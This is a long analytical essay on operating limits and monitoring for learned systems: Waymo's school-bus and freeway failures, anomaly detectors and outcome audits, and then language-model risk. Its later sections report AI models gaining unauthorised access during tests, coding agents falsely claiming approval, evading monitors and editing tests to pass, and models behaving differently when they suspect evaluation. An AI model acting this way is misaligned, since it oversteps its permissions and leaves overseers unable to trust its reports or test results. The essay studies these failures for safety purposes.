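Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped to load or unload children. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began passing stopped buses, although nothing about the buses or roads had changed. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused the problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on to clear the path.

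The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers noticed that such events had become more common, found the cause in October, and updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

No one could have detected this change from road type, speed or weather. Tests of the earlier software no longer showed how the cars behaved, much as testing one retina network reveals little about another trained the same way. The behaviour also resembles goal misgeneralization, since the cars drove competently but prioritized a courtesy over the law. But Waymo had deliberately built in the courtesy, and it does not explain in its report which parts of the decision the software had learned.

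The update did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car passing a bus that was loading students in Austin on 12 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

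Austin's school district, which counted 19 incidents, had instead asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when students are usually picked up and dropped off. In Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused to stop operating near schools, according to the district's account in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

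The district's request would have used time of day as a proxy for the presence of a loading bus. Such a limit works even if the software misjudges every bus it encounters. It would have prevented many harmless Waymo trips and failed to cover buses running outside the usual hours.

### Which failures were inside the envelope

| Failure | Most likely classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No verdict | California's terms do not apply in Arizona |
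| Coned-off freeway lanes, May and autumn 2026 | Mishandled condition, followed by a possible exit | Whether a closed lane counts as permitted road |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Unlisted condition | Whether the car recognised the manoeuvre |
| Officer hidden from view, 2026 | Unlisted condition | Where it happened and what the car detected |
| School buses, from September 2025 | Mishandled condition | Texas terms may differ from California's |
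| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Mishandled condition | Whether the Texas terms excluded flooding |

The coned-off lanes are the hardest to classify. Waymo's permit covered freeways, which might include construction on them, but the statement refers to roads "accessible" for ride-hailing, and a lane behind cones is accessible only to the road crew. On that reading, the cars left their envelope when they entered the lanes. However, each car crossed the cones from an open part of the road, which in California was inside the envelope, so the mistake began there.

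The flooded roads show a gap in the classification. Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because, on faster roads, a car that detected a lane possibly too flooded to cross might slow down without stopping, as the company reported to NHTSA (2026). If the envelope excluded such water, the car detected that it was leaving the envelope but responded badly, a failure that fits none of the three types. Waymo's interim remedy added weather-related constraints, according to NHTSA, which suggests that the earlier limits had not excluded these situations.

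How people classify a failure also depends on how specifically they describe it. The car at first correctly handled the condition "an officer is directing traffic", but hardly anyone would have thought to list "an officer is directing traffic and has just disappeared behind something". A critic can nearly always add enough detail to make a failure's cause look unlisted, while a defender can describe the same failure so broadly that it looks like ordinary driving done badly.

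None of the failures in the table is a clear case of a car leaving its permitted conditions without detecting it. This is partly because Waymo's cars may use every type of road at any hour, so they have few ways to leave those conditions. If the permit had excluded active construction zones, some of these failures would have counted as exits. But that limit would not have stopped a car that failed to recognise the construction zone, because the car could not have detected that the limit applied.

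An older case shows that a fallback can also fail because of an unlisted condition. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and recalled 950 cars. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a minor crash, but it was unsafe here because a person was under the car, which could not be determined from the street, the speed or the weather.

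### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's defenders can reply that every driver makes mistakes and that a permit should depend on overall risk. The company does very well by that standard. Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats alongside the news of the recalls.

An earlier comparison shows how Waymo arrives at such figures. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of that January. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, adjusting the human figures for unreported minor crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

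Differences this large are hard to explain away, even though Waymo's own staff did the analysis. They are good evidence that a service with stated limits can be much safer than ordinary driving in the situations it usually meets. The distance driven is too short to show much about deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would have been expected to cause fewer than one over that distance. The human benchmark also covered surface streets and left out freeways, where the construction-zone entries happened.

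A fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle a rare condition very badly. Suppose Waymo's cars met a coned-off lane once in every 100,000 miles and drove into half of them. They would make this mistake once in 200,000 miles. If one mistake in 100 led to a crash, that would add one crash per 20 million miles, which would barely change the overall rate. But the construction workers behind the cones would be in much more danger than that rate suggests, and a city with more roadworks could have a noticeably higher crash rate.

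The defenders' argument is therefore strongest when the mix of situations stays roughly the same. Waymo has been expanding to new cities, larger areas and freeways, each of which can change that mix. A regulator could let the service continue on the streets it covers because of the crash comparison, and still ask for separate evidence before allowing it onto other roads.

### Removing freeways from the envelope

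California banned Waymo from freeways by narrowing the operating conditions its permits allow. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV added a freeway restriction to the deployment permit, and MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it also changed the driverless-testing permit. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

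This supports the engineering case for explicit limits. A car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, so restricting one coarse, recorded variable, road type, removed the whole problem. Nobody had to know whether the cars drove between the cones because of their perception or their priorities. Waymo had used the same approach when it restricted freeway driving in April and May.

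Excluding freeways is also a drastic remedy, because it rules out every freeway trip to prevent a small number of failures. It works only if the hidden condition is confined to freeways. City streets have roadworks too, and officers direct traffic by hand mainly at ordinary intersections, where the cars are still allowed to drive.

In each case, someone changed the operating limits only after cars had failed. Waymo first restricted freeway driving after six entries in Phoenix, restricted it again after seven more in California, and then lifted the restriction. Another 11 entries followed before it withdrew from freeways nationwide. The delay was tolerable because the reported entries in the autumn hurt nobody, but it would have been much harder to defend if a crew had been working in a car's path.

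The construction-zone and school-bus records show that a company can identify a condition, announce a remedy and still see the same kind of failure months later. Adding a condition to the list is therefore not enough to show that the car can handle it. Hogan expects Waymo to learn the informal side of driving "recall by recall", as human drivers learn it from experience, and it may well do so.

### What incident reports would have to record

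NHTSA requires operators to report certain crashes and state whether the car was within its operational design domain. Waymo answered "Yes" for a freeway crash in California, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), and for another in Arizona. Waymo's domain is so wide that this answer is almost automatic, and it doesn't show whether a condition the domain doesn't list contributed to the crash.

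A more useful system would also cover failures that cause no crash, since the autumn lane entries and the school-bus violations behind the 2025 recall involved no collisions. For its school-bus inquiry, NHTSA defined an incident by what the car did, such as passing a bus with its stop arm extended. Regulators could likewise define entering a closed lane or disobeying an officer as an incident.

Each report should include the exact operating limits in force at that place and the value of every variable they cover at the time. It should identify the software release by date, because the school-bus fault appeared with one release. It should also state what the car detected and when, and why it acted as it did. For the seven cars in the Bay Area, those details would show whether each car failed to recognise what was there or recognised it but gave it the wrong priority.

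The operator should not classify the failure. Two reviewers with no stake in the result could each read the envelope and the car's log, write down the condition that led to the failure, and then decide whether the envelope excluded it, permitted it or did not mention it. They should agree beforehand how finely to describe conditions, and the regulator should publish how often the reviewers disagree.

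Reports would also need to identify incidents that share a site and a cause, so that analysts don't treat seven failures at one confusing set of cones as independent. About 385 independent incidents would be enough to estimate the share that occurred under permitted conditions to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The 24 freeway entries that Waymo described in 2026 would give a margin of about 20 points even if they were all independent, which they almost certainly were not.

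Finally, operators would have to report how often their cars met the same condition and handled it properly. If Waymo's cars entered seven coned-off lanes in the Bay Area in May, their failure rate was 0.35% if they encountered 2,000 such lanes, but 70% if they encountered ten. Waymo's June report is compatible with either rate.

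## Can monitoring during operation make up for missing variables?

Incident reports arrive after the failure, but a monitor that runs alongside the system might help sooner. It might also help when the list of dangerous conditions is incomplete. A new lorry driver whose training never mentioned flooded underpasses can still see that something is wrong and stop. If a learned system could likewise detect an unfamiliar condition and switch to a safe fallback, its designers wouldn't need to list every dangerous condition.

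### What a monitor can check

A hospital program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays could be monitored in three ways. An envelope check compares recorded variables, such as the scanner model and the patient's age, with the permitted values, but it can't respond to a variable that nobody listed. An input detector raises an alarm if the X-ray itself looks too different from the training images. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. In an outcome check, radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays and raise an alarm if the program is wrong too often. The outcome check works whatever the cause of the errors, but it needs correct answers and can only react to failures that have already happened.

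The hope that a system will notice unfamiliar conditions rests mostly on the input detector, but unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones the system gets wrong. A program trained only on handwritten digits may read typed ones perfectly. The network described earlier did badly on X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, although such X-rays were not unusual. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the typed digits needlessly and fail to flag the X-rays.

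### Recognising the conditions on the list

An envelope check depends on correct readings. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. If a thermometer reports 40 °C and the check treats it as 40 °F, it will classify a heatwave as a cool day.

Many road conditions have no simple sensor. A car can measure its speed directly, but it needs a camera and some interpretation to tell that the lane markings have worn away. Engineers would normally train a separate program for each such condition. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) instead tried vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text and can look for a condition from a written description. They collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions, including signs, road markings, weather and problems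 such as hard-to-read signs.

With a plain list of all 232 conditions, GPT-4o had a recall of 40%, meaning that it named the intended condition for 40% of the photographs. The best method divided the list among five prompts, such as one for weather and one for signs, and gave step-by-step instructions on what to look for. This raised recall to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73% with these prompts, though only 69% on weather. Asking GPT-4o to recheck its answers lowered recall to 36%. Asking it to identify the type of road first lowered recall to 22%, because an early mistake could rule out the right answer later.

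Ünal and colleagues consider 73% recall too low for a car to rely on while driving. Newer models have since overtaken the two tested here, so recall is probably higher now. But the researchers chose photographs that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight. Each photograph had only one label, so the test couldn't count false alarms. On a second collection, with fewer and more common kinds of object, GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, but 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini found 98%, and 29% of its detections were wrong.

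The technique could still ease one problem with revising an envelope, which is that old records lack values for a newly added variable. Someone would still have to name the condition, but a vision-language model could then go through stored camera footage and fill in many of the missing values. Ünal and colleagues recommend offline work of this kind, such as auditing a route before any car drives it, because people can then correct the model's mistakes.

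### Recognising the unfamiliar

An input detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it seems, and the developer picks a threshold that lets through, say, 95% of familiar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores don't establish whether an input came from a different source. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for the input lie from those of the training inputs, and others measure how uncertain the classifier's choice of label is.

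The difference matters because a classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A distance-based score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

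Networks trained on far more categories had the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images, scores based on uncertainty also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These scores can also wrongly reject familiar images, since a photograph of several familiar objects makes a network uncertain.

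In another experiment, the researchers kept only the features that best separated the familiar images from one particular set of unfamiliar ones, and the AUC of the distance score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the best features for one set made the detector worse on others. So a designer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect in order to build a good detector, and a designer who knew that could often have put it on the list.

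Several popular remedies have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a "something else" category containing cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training a classifier to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images improved detection in most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar images, which the classifier should have handled.

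Knowing exactly how common each reading is in normal operation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a sensor's normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 2. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally rare in normal operation, so a detector that has learned only how common each reading is in normal operation must treat them alike. But a reading of 2 is about seven times as likely with the fault as without it, while a reading of −2 is only about 1/400 as likely.

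Later work has found more problems with unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, report that many detectors confidently accept such inputs, and that a stronger network can make this worse. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, show that detectors can even score the unfamiliar items as more normal than the familiar ones.

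Detectors have improved as developers have begun building them on models trained on very broad data. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, calls the improvements major but adds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Most of Li and colleagues' results concern new kinds of object, which may be harder to detect than a cracked lens or a dead camera. Even a detector that catches only a third of unfamiliar inputs catches some that are not on any list, so it is worth adding as an extra safeguard, but it doesn't justify claiming that the list no longer needs to be complete.

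### Faults that leave each reading looking normal

An input detector has even less evidence of a fault that changes how a system's signals affect one another but leaves each signal within its usual pattern. For example, an insulin pump with a partly blocked tube may report its usual doses, and the patient's glucose may stay within its usual range for a while, but each dose now lowers glucose by less than it should. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, call such situations "unknown unknowns" if they were absent from development and testing.

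They built eight benchmarks. Six are simulations: two of drones (UAVEMA and UAVSimG), two of an aircraft (F8Stuck and F8Slow) and two of automated insulin delivery (AIDPhantom and AIDCartridge). The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked tube in a Medtronic drug-delivery device and one of epileptic seizures in brain signals. Both the training and test data contain ordinary anomalies, but only the test data contain unknown unknowns.

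Banerjee and Gupta also found that two common practices had inflated the published scores of existing detectors. One counts a whole faulty period as detected if the detector flags a single moment of it, however late. The other sets the alarm threshold using the test data and their correct answers. When both practices were used, even an algorithm with no training could match or beat the leading detectors. The detectors did much worse on the new benchmarks, where neither practice was used.

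Their remedy, SPIE-AD, monitors the relations between signals. It assumes that a short equation describes how the signals change over time, and it estimates the equation's coefficients again for each stretch of data. In the insulin example, one coefficient would be how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose. The method needs no examples of faults. It estimates the range of the coefficients in normal operation and raises an alarm when a new set falls outside it.

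An online summary of *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of the eight benchmarks, without either of the two practices.

| Benchmark | Best existing detector | SPIE-AD |
|---|---|---|
| UAVEMA (simulated drone) | 36.0 | 96.5 |
| UAVSimG (simulated drone) | 64.3 | 94.2 |
| F8Stuck (simulated aircraft) | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| AIDCartridge (simulated insulin delivery) | 13.8 | 91.5 |
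| Medtronic (real blocked tube) | 57.9 | 70.0 |
| Epilepsy (real seizures) | 33.1 | 69.0 |

This is good evidence that a monitor can catch a fault nobody listed, if engineers know what kind of equation the system should obey. SPIE-AD uses the same signals as the detectors it beat, so those signals contained the necessary information. The faults were hidden only from methods that looked for unusual readings. SPIE-AD would also miss a latent variable that leaves no trace in the signals.

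The method also scores much lower on real recordings than on simulations, and engineers have to tune it separately for each application. It suits pumps and aircraft, whose physics can be described in a few terms, but nobody has a short equation for what a camera sees on a city street. Because the researchers selected faults that leave individual readings looking normal, the benchmarks don't show how common such faults are in practice.

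### Checking a sample of outcomes

Some failures involve neither an unusual input nor an unusual relation between signals. To find these failures, somebody has to check whether the system's answers were right. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* argues more generally that a model cannot detect its own confident errors, so the corrections must come from outside the model.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a check can run continuously. Labelled cases from before deployment give an upper limit on the normal failure rate. As labelled cases arrive from deployment, the monitor calculates a lower limit on the average failure rate so far. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than an agreed tolerance. A harmless shift should therefore not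 trigger it, even if the inputs look very unusual. The limits account for repeated checking, so operators can check the results after every batch without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above the level they chose.

Correct labels are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues supplement them with guesses from another model. Suppose the second model judges 3% of 10,000 unlabelled cases to be failures. On 200 cases that people have checked, it finds five failures (2.5%) and the people find eight (4%). The monitor adds the 1.5-point difference to the 3% and estimates a failure rate of 4.5%. This correction removes any systematic bias in the guesses even if the second model is poor, but a poor model saves little labelling. Methods that use no labels need hard-to-verify assumptions about the deployed model's confidence.

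An average over the whole deployment can respond slowly to a change in the failure rate. If a system fails in 1% of cases for 99 days and in 2% after that, the average takes another 99 days to reach 1.5%, even if the operators know every outcome. They can restart the average or use only recent cases, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How many labels it takes to notice a doubling

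Suppose the failure rate was 1% and has risen to 2%. The operators label a fixed number of randomly chosen cases and run a one-sided exact binomial test once, at the 5% significance level, so the chance of an alarm is at most 5% if the rate is still 1%. They also want an 80% chance of an alarm (80% power) if the rate is now 2%.

To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, operators need about 900 labelled cases and should raise the alarm if 15 or more are failures. They would expect nine failures at the old rate and 18 at the new one. This calculation assumes that the old rate is known exactly. If it is estimated from a test sample as large as the monitoring sample, each sample needs about 1,800 cases.

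The system keeps working while the operators collect the 900 labels. If they label one case in every 100, the system handles 90,000 cases in that time and fails about 1,800 times, 900 more than at the old rate.

The number of labels needed grows as failures become rarer, because the test needs enough labels to expect about nine failures at the old rate, whatever that rate is. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 9,000 labels, and detecting one from one in a million to two in a million takes about nine million. Larger rises, like the one in the earlier example of a hidden condition, take far fewer.

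### Using a small audit to find weak spots

A few hundred labels can also show where a system has become unreliable. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) keep the original classifier and split the new labelled cases into two parts. They use one part to train a second program, the audit model, to predict from each input whether the classifier will be right. They use the other to calibrate prediction sets that take the audit model's output into account. The sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, even if the audit model is inaccurate.

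In one test, a classifier trained on clear photographs of ten kinds of object was given new photographs, 10% of which had badly distorted contrast. Ordinary prediction sets contained the correct label for 90% of the images overall, but for only 44% of the images on which the classifier was least reliable.

When 15% of the photographs were distorted, the figure for the least reliable images was 54% with ordinary sets and 87% with one version of the audited sets. But the audited sets for these images contained 8.3 of the ten possible labels on average, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary sets. A set that large gives almost no information about what is in the picture, but it still works as a monitor, because an operator can see from its size not to rely on the classifier.

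Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier that detects tumours in tissue images. They trained it at one hospital and drew 10% of the new images from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled cases, the audited sets covered the unreliable images better than ordinary sets and were about the same size on average.

Another version of the method guarantees 90% coverage separately for reliable and unreliable inputs, but the guarantee weakens if the audit model misclassifies them. If the truly unreliable inputs make up 10% of cases and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all cases, the guarantee for the unreliable ones falls to 0.90 − 1.1 × (0.02 / 0.10), or 68%. Operators also have to repeat the audit when conditions change.

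### Whether the alarm comes in time

Defenders of monitoring can reply that no single check has to be perfect. An input detector can raise an alarm before the system acts, an outcome check can find failures on inputs that looked familiar, and a safe fallback limits the damage in the meantime. This is convincing for a program that sorts letters, because nine hundred extra letters in the wrong bag are only a nuisance, and the post office can correct the program once it has counted them.

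It is less convincing for a car. A detector that lets through 95% of familiar inputs raises a false alarm on the other 5%. If it checks the camera once a second, it raises an average of three false alarms a minute, though in practice they would come in clusters. To cut this to one false alarm in ten hours of driving, the developer would have to let through all but one in 36,000 familiar inputs, and the detector would then miss even more of the unfamiliar ones. Ünal and colleagues also point out that when a false alarm triggers an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic, the fallback is itself a hazard.

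Outcome checks, by contrast, can detect a rise in risk only by counting the harm it causes. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a self-driving lorry on a freeway. By the same calculation as before, detecting that this risk had doubled would take about 900 million hours of driving, during which about 18 people would die.

Dietterich therefore recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new way of failing before it hurts anyone. If near misses were 10,000 times as common as deaths and doubled along with them, 90,000 hours of driving would be enough to detect the doubling, or 90 hours for each lorry in a fleet of 1,000. Waymo had a warning of this kind when its cars entered closed freeway lanes and nobody was hurt.

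However, a near miss helps only if somebody recognises it. Dietterich describes a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, the car records that it kept its distance. To count this as a near miss, the monitor would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich proposes using causal models for this, and suggests it as a doctoral thesis topic.

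## Language models: when the relevant condition is how the model reads its situation

A robotaxi or a scan reader does one job, so its developers know roughly where to look for dangerous conditions. A general-purpose language model can draft a will, repair a program or answer questions about a rash, and its developer can't foresee every use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (written for the security company Trail of Bits in 2023 and posted on a research archive in 2026), Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of such a model until someone defines its use, because it has too many possible applications and each brings its own harms.

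Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore thinks each intended use of a model should have its own operating envelope and risk assessment, and that it is unproductive to insist on evaluating the model for every conceivable task first.

### An envelope for one assistant

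Khlaaf's envelope has five categories. The application is the field of use, such as law, journalism or health. Users and agents include everyone involved, from the person typing to the workers who label training data. The vector is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface. Protected characteristics include race, age and disability. Assets are what an organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power.

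Assessors then use these categories as columns in a table of hazards. Each row lists a hazard, its trigger, the relevant entry in each category and the likely harm. Assessors also rate the hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin-cancer program whose training data represented some groups badly. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, the protected characteristic is race, and the rating is 2B, a critical harm that will probably occur. The assessors propose a remedy and rate the hazard again, repeating the process until no undesirable risk remains.

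Suppose a company wants a language model to fix bugs in its payroll program. An envelope in Khlaaf's categories might include these entries:

| Category | Permitted condition | How the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The assistant edits only the payroll program | Automatically, through file permissions |
| Application | It changes what people are paid only to correct an error | Someone has to judge what counts as an error |
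| Users and agents | Only the 12 payroll engineers give it tasks | Automatically, through their logins |
| Users and agents | An engineer reviews every change | A log shows the approval, but not whether the engineer read the change |
| Vector | It has no internet connection | Automatically, by trying to connect |
| Protected characteristics | No change puts a protected group at an unfair disadvantage | A program can compare pay before and after, but someone has to judge fairness |
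| Assets | It cannot read bank passwords | Automatically, through access controls |

The automatic entries work much like a car's speed limit if the company measures them directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An envelope check based on the test's description would have passed on every condition.

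The company couldn't rely on the assistant's own account either. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves. Some agents added unauthorised changes to the main version of a program, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

The entries that need interpretation are harder to check because every step may be allowed while the whole sequence does harm. An assistant trying to speed up the payroll run could simplify a tax calculation and then edit the test that would have caught the mistake. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model that works on long tasks. After several incidents, it paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to consider where a sequence of actions was heading, as well as whether each action was allowed. The payroll company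 could use a second language model to make that judgement, but it would then depend on another learned system with its own failures.

### A condition that testing changes

Even a much longer table of observable operating conditions would omit how the assistant interprets its situation. It might take a bug report as a real request or as a test of whether it cheats, though the files, user and permissions would be the same in both cases. In Khlaaf's hazard table, an assessor could enter "the model believes this is a test" as a trigger event, but would have no way to rate how often it happens. Khlaaf excludes likelihood estimates from her method because a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

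Researchers use the terms "evaluation awareness" and "test awareness" for a model's recognition that it is in a test. This is an unusual latent variable because a model will probably suspect a test more often when it is in one, whereas a coned-off lane might be about as common in road tests as in service. Testing therefore changes the mix of hidden conditions, even if the testers copy every recorded condition exactly.

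Suppose the payroll assistant tampers with a software test in 0.1% of the sessions it classifies as evaluations and in 2% of those it classifies as real work. If it classifies 90% of test sessions as evaluations, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. If it classifies only 5% of real sessions as evaluations, the rate in use is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 1.9%. Running ten times as many test sessions would make the 0.29% estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be far below the rate in use.

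The error can also go in the other direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for test awareness, points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences.

### What testers have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching, so the text available to a monitor can depend on what the model believes.

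The 96% figure shows that the model raised the possibility of a test, but not that it reached that conclusion or changed its behaviour. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary work, where a model might raise the same possibility. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of attempts to bypass Beam's safeguards. This suggests that most of the evaluations didn't look especially artificial, but the report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

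Anthropic has also tried to detect unspoken awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether awareness had made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and readers can't correct the test results without one.

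Experiments that change what a model is told come closer to an answer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative study, lasting a couple of days, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The study used a single, deliberately obvious trap, so the drop may be larger or smaller on other tasks.

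Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The agents had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and a wrong purpose lowered it.

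This result and peralice's both fit the idea that models respond to what they think a test rewards, though they seem to conflict at first. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also stated a purpose, which was to measure agents' behaviour. If that idea is right, a yes-or-no entry for "believes it is in a test" would be too coarse, just as "city street, night" was too coarse for a dark traffic signal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from eight experiments on 37 open models, and asks anyone making a safety claim to specify which kind of awareness they measured.

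Test awareness may also have little effect on many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on it, and cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. It also cites a study in which voiced awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. These findings are a good reason not to treat the 96% as a measure of deception, although they don't show how this year's strongest models behave.

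AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. Even AISI and Anthropic, which have the best access, disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the tests explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same test results but different behaviour afterwards, like the two worlds in the theorems on domain adaptation.

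Developers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. If the model can't tell the test from a real conversation, its beliefs about its situation should be roughly as common in the test as in real use, and the test result should carry over. This is harder for an agent that acts over many hours, because the testers must also imitate every program and website it might use.

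Zhang avoided the problem by looking at real sessions. About 2% of them contained severe cases of overstating success, and about another 2% contained severe cases of evading a monitor. This measurement needs no theory of what the agents believed, but it depends on whose sessions were studied. These came from a public collection and from the coding work of Transluce, which published the study. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the users, environments and conditions behind a measurement are part of the claim it supports. The payroll company could therefore treat these rates as a warning, but not as an estimate of how often its own assistant would do the same.

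### Bad behaviour confined to particular contexts

A model can also respond to cues that have nothing to do with testing. Some experiments have created such cues through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. It then began praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether three proposed remedies remove this behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts.

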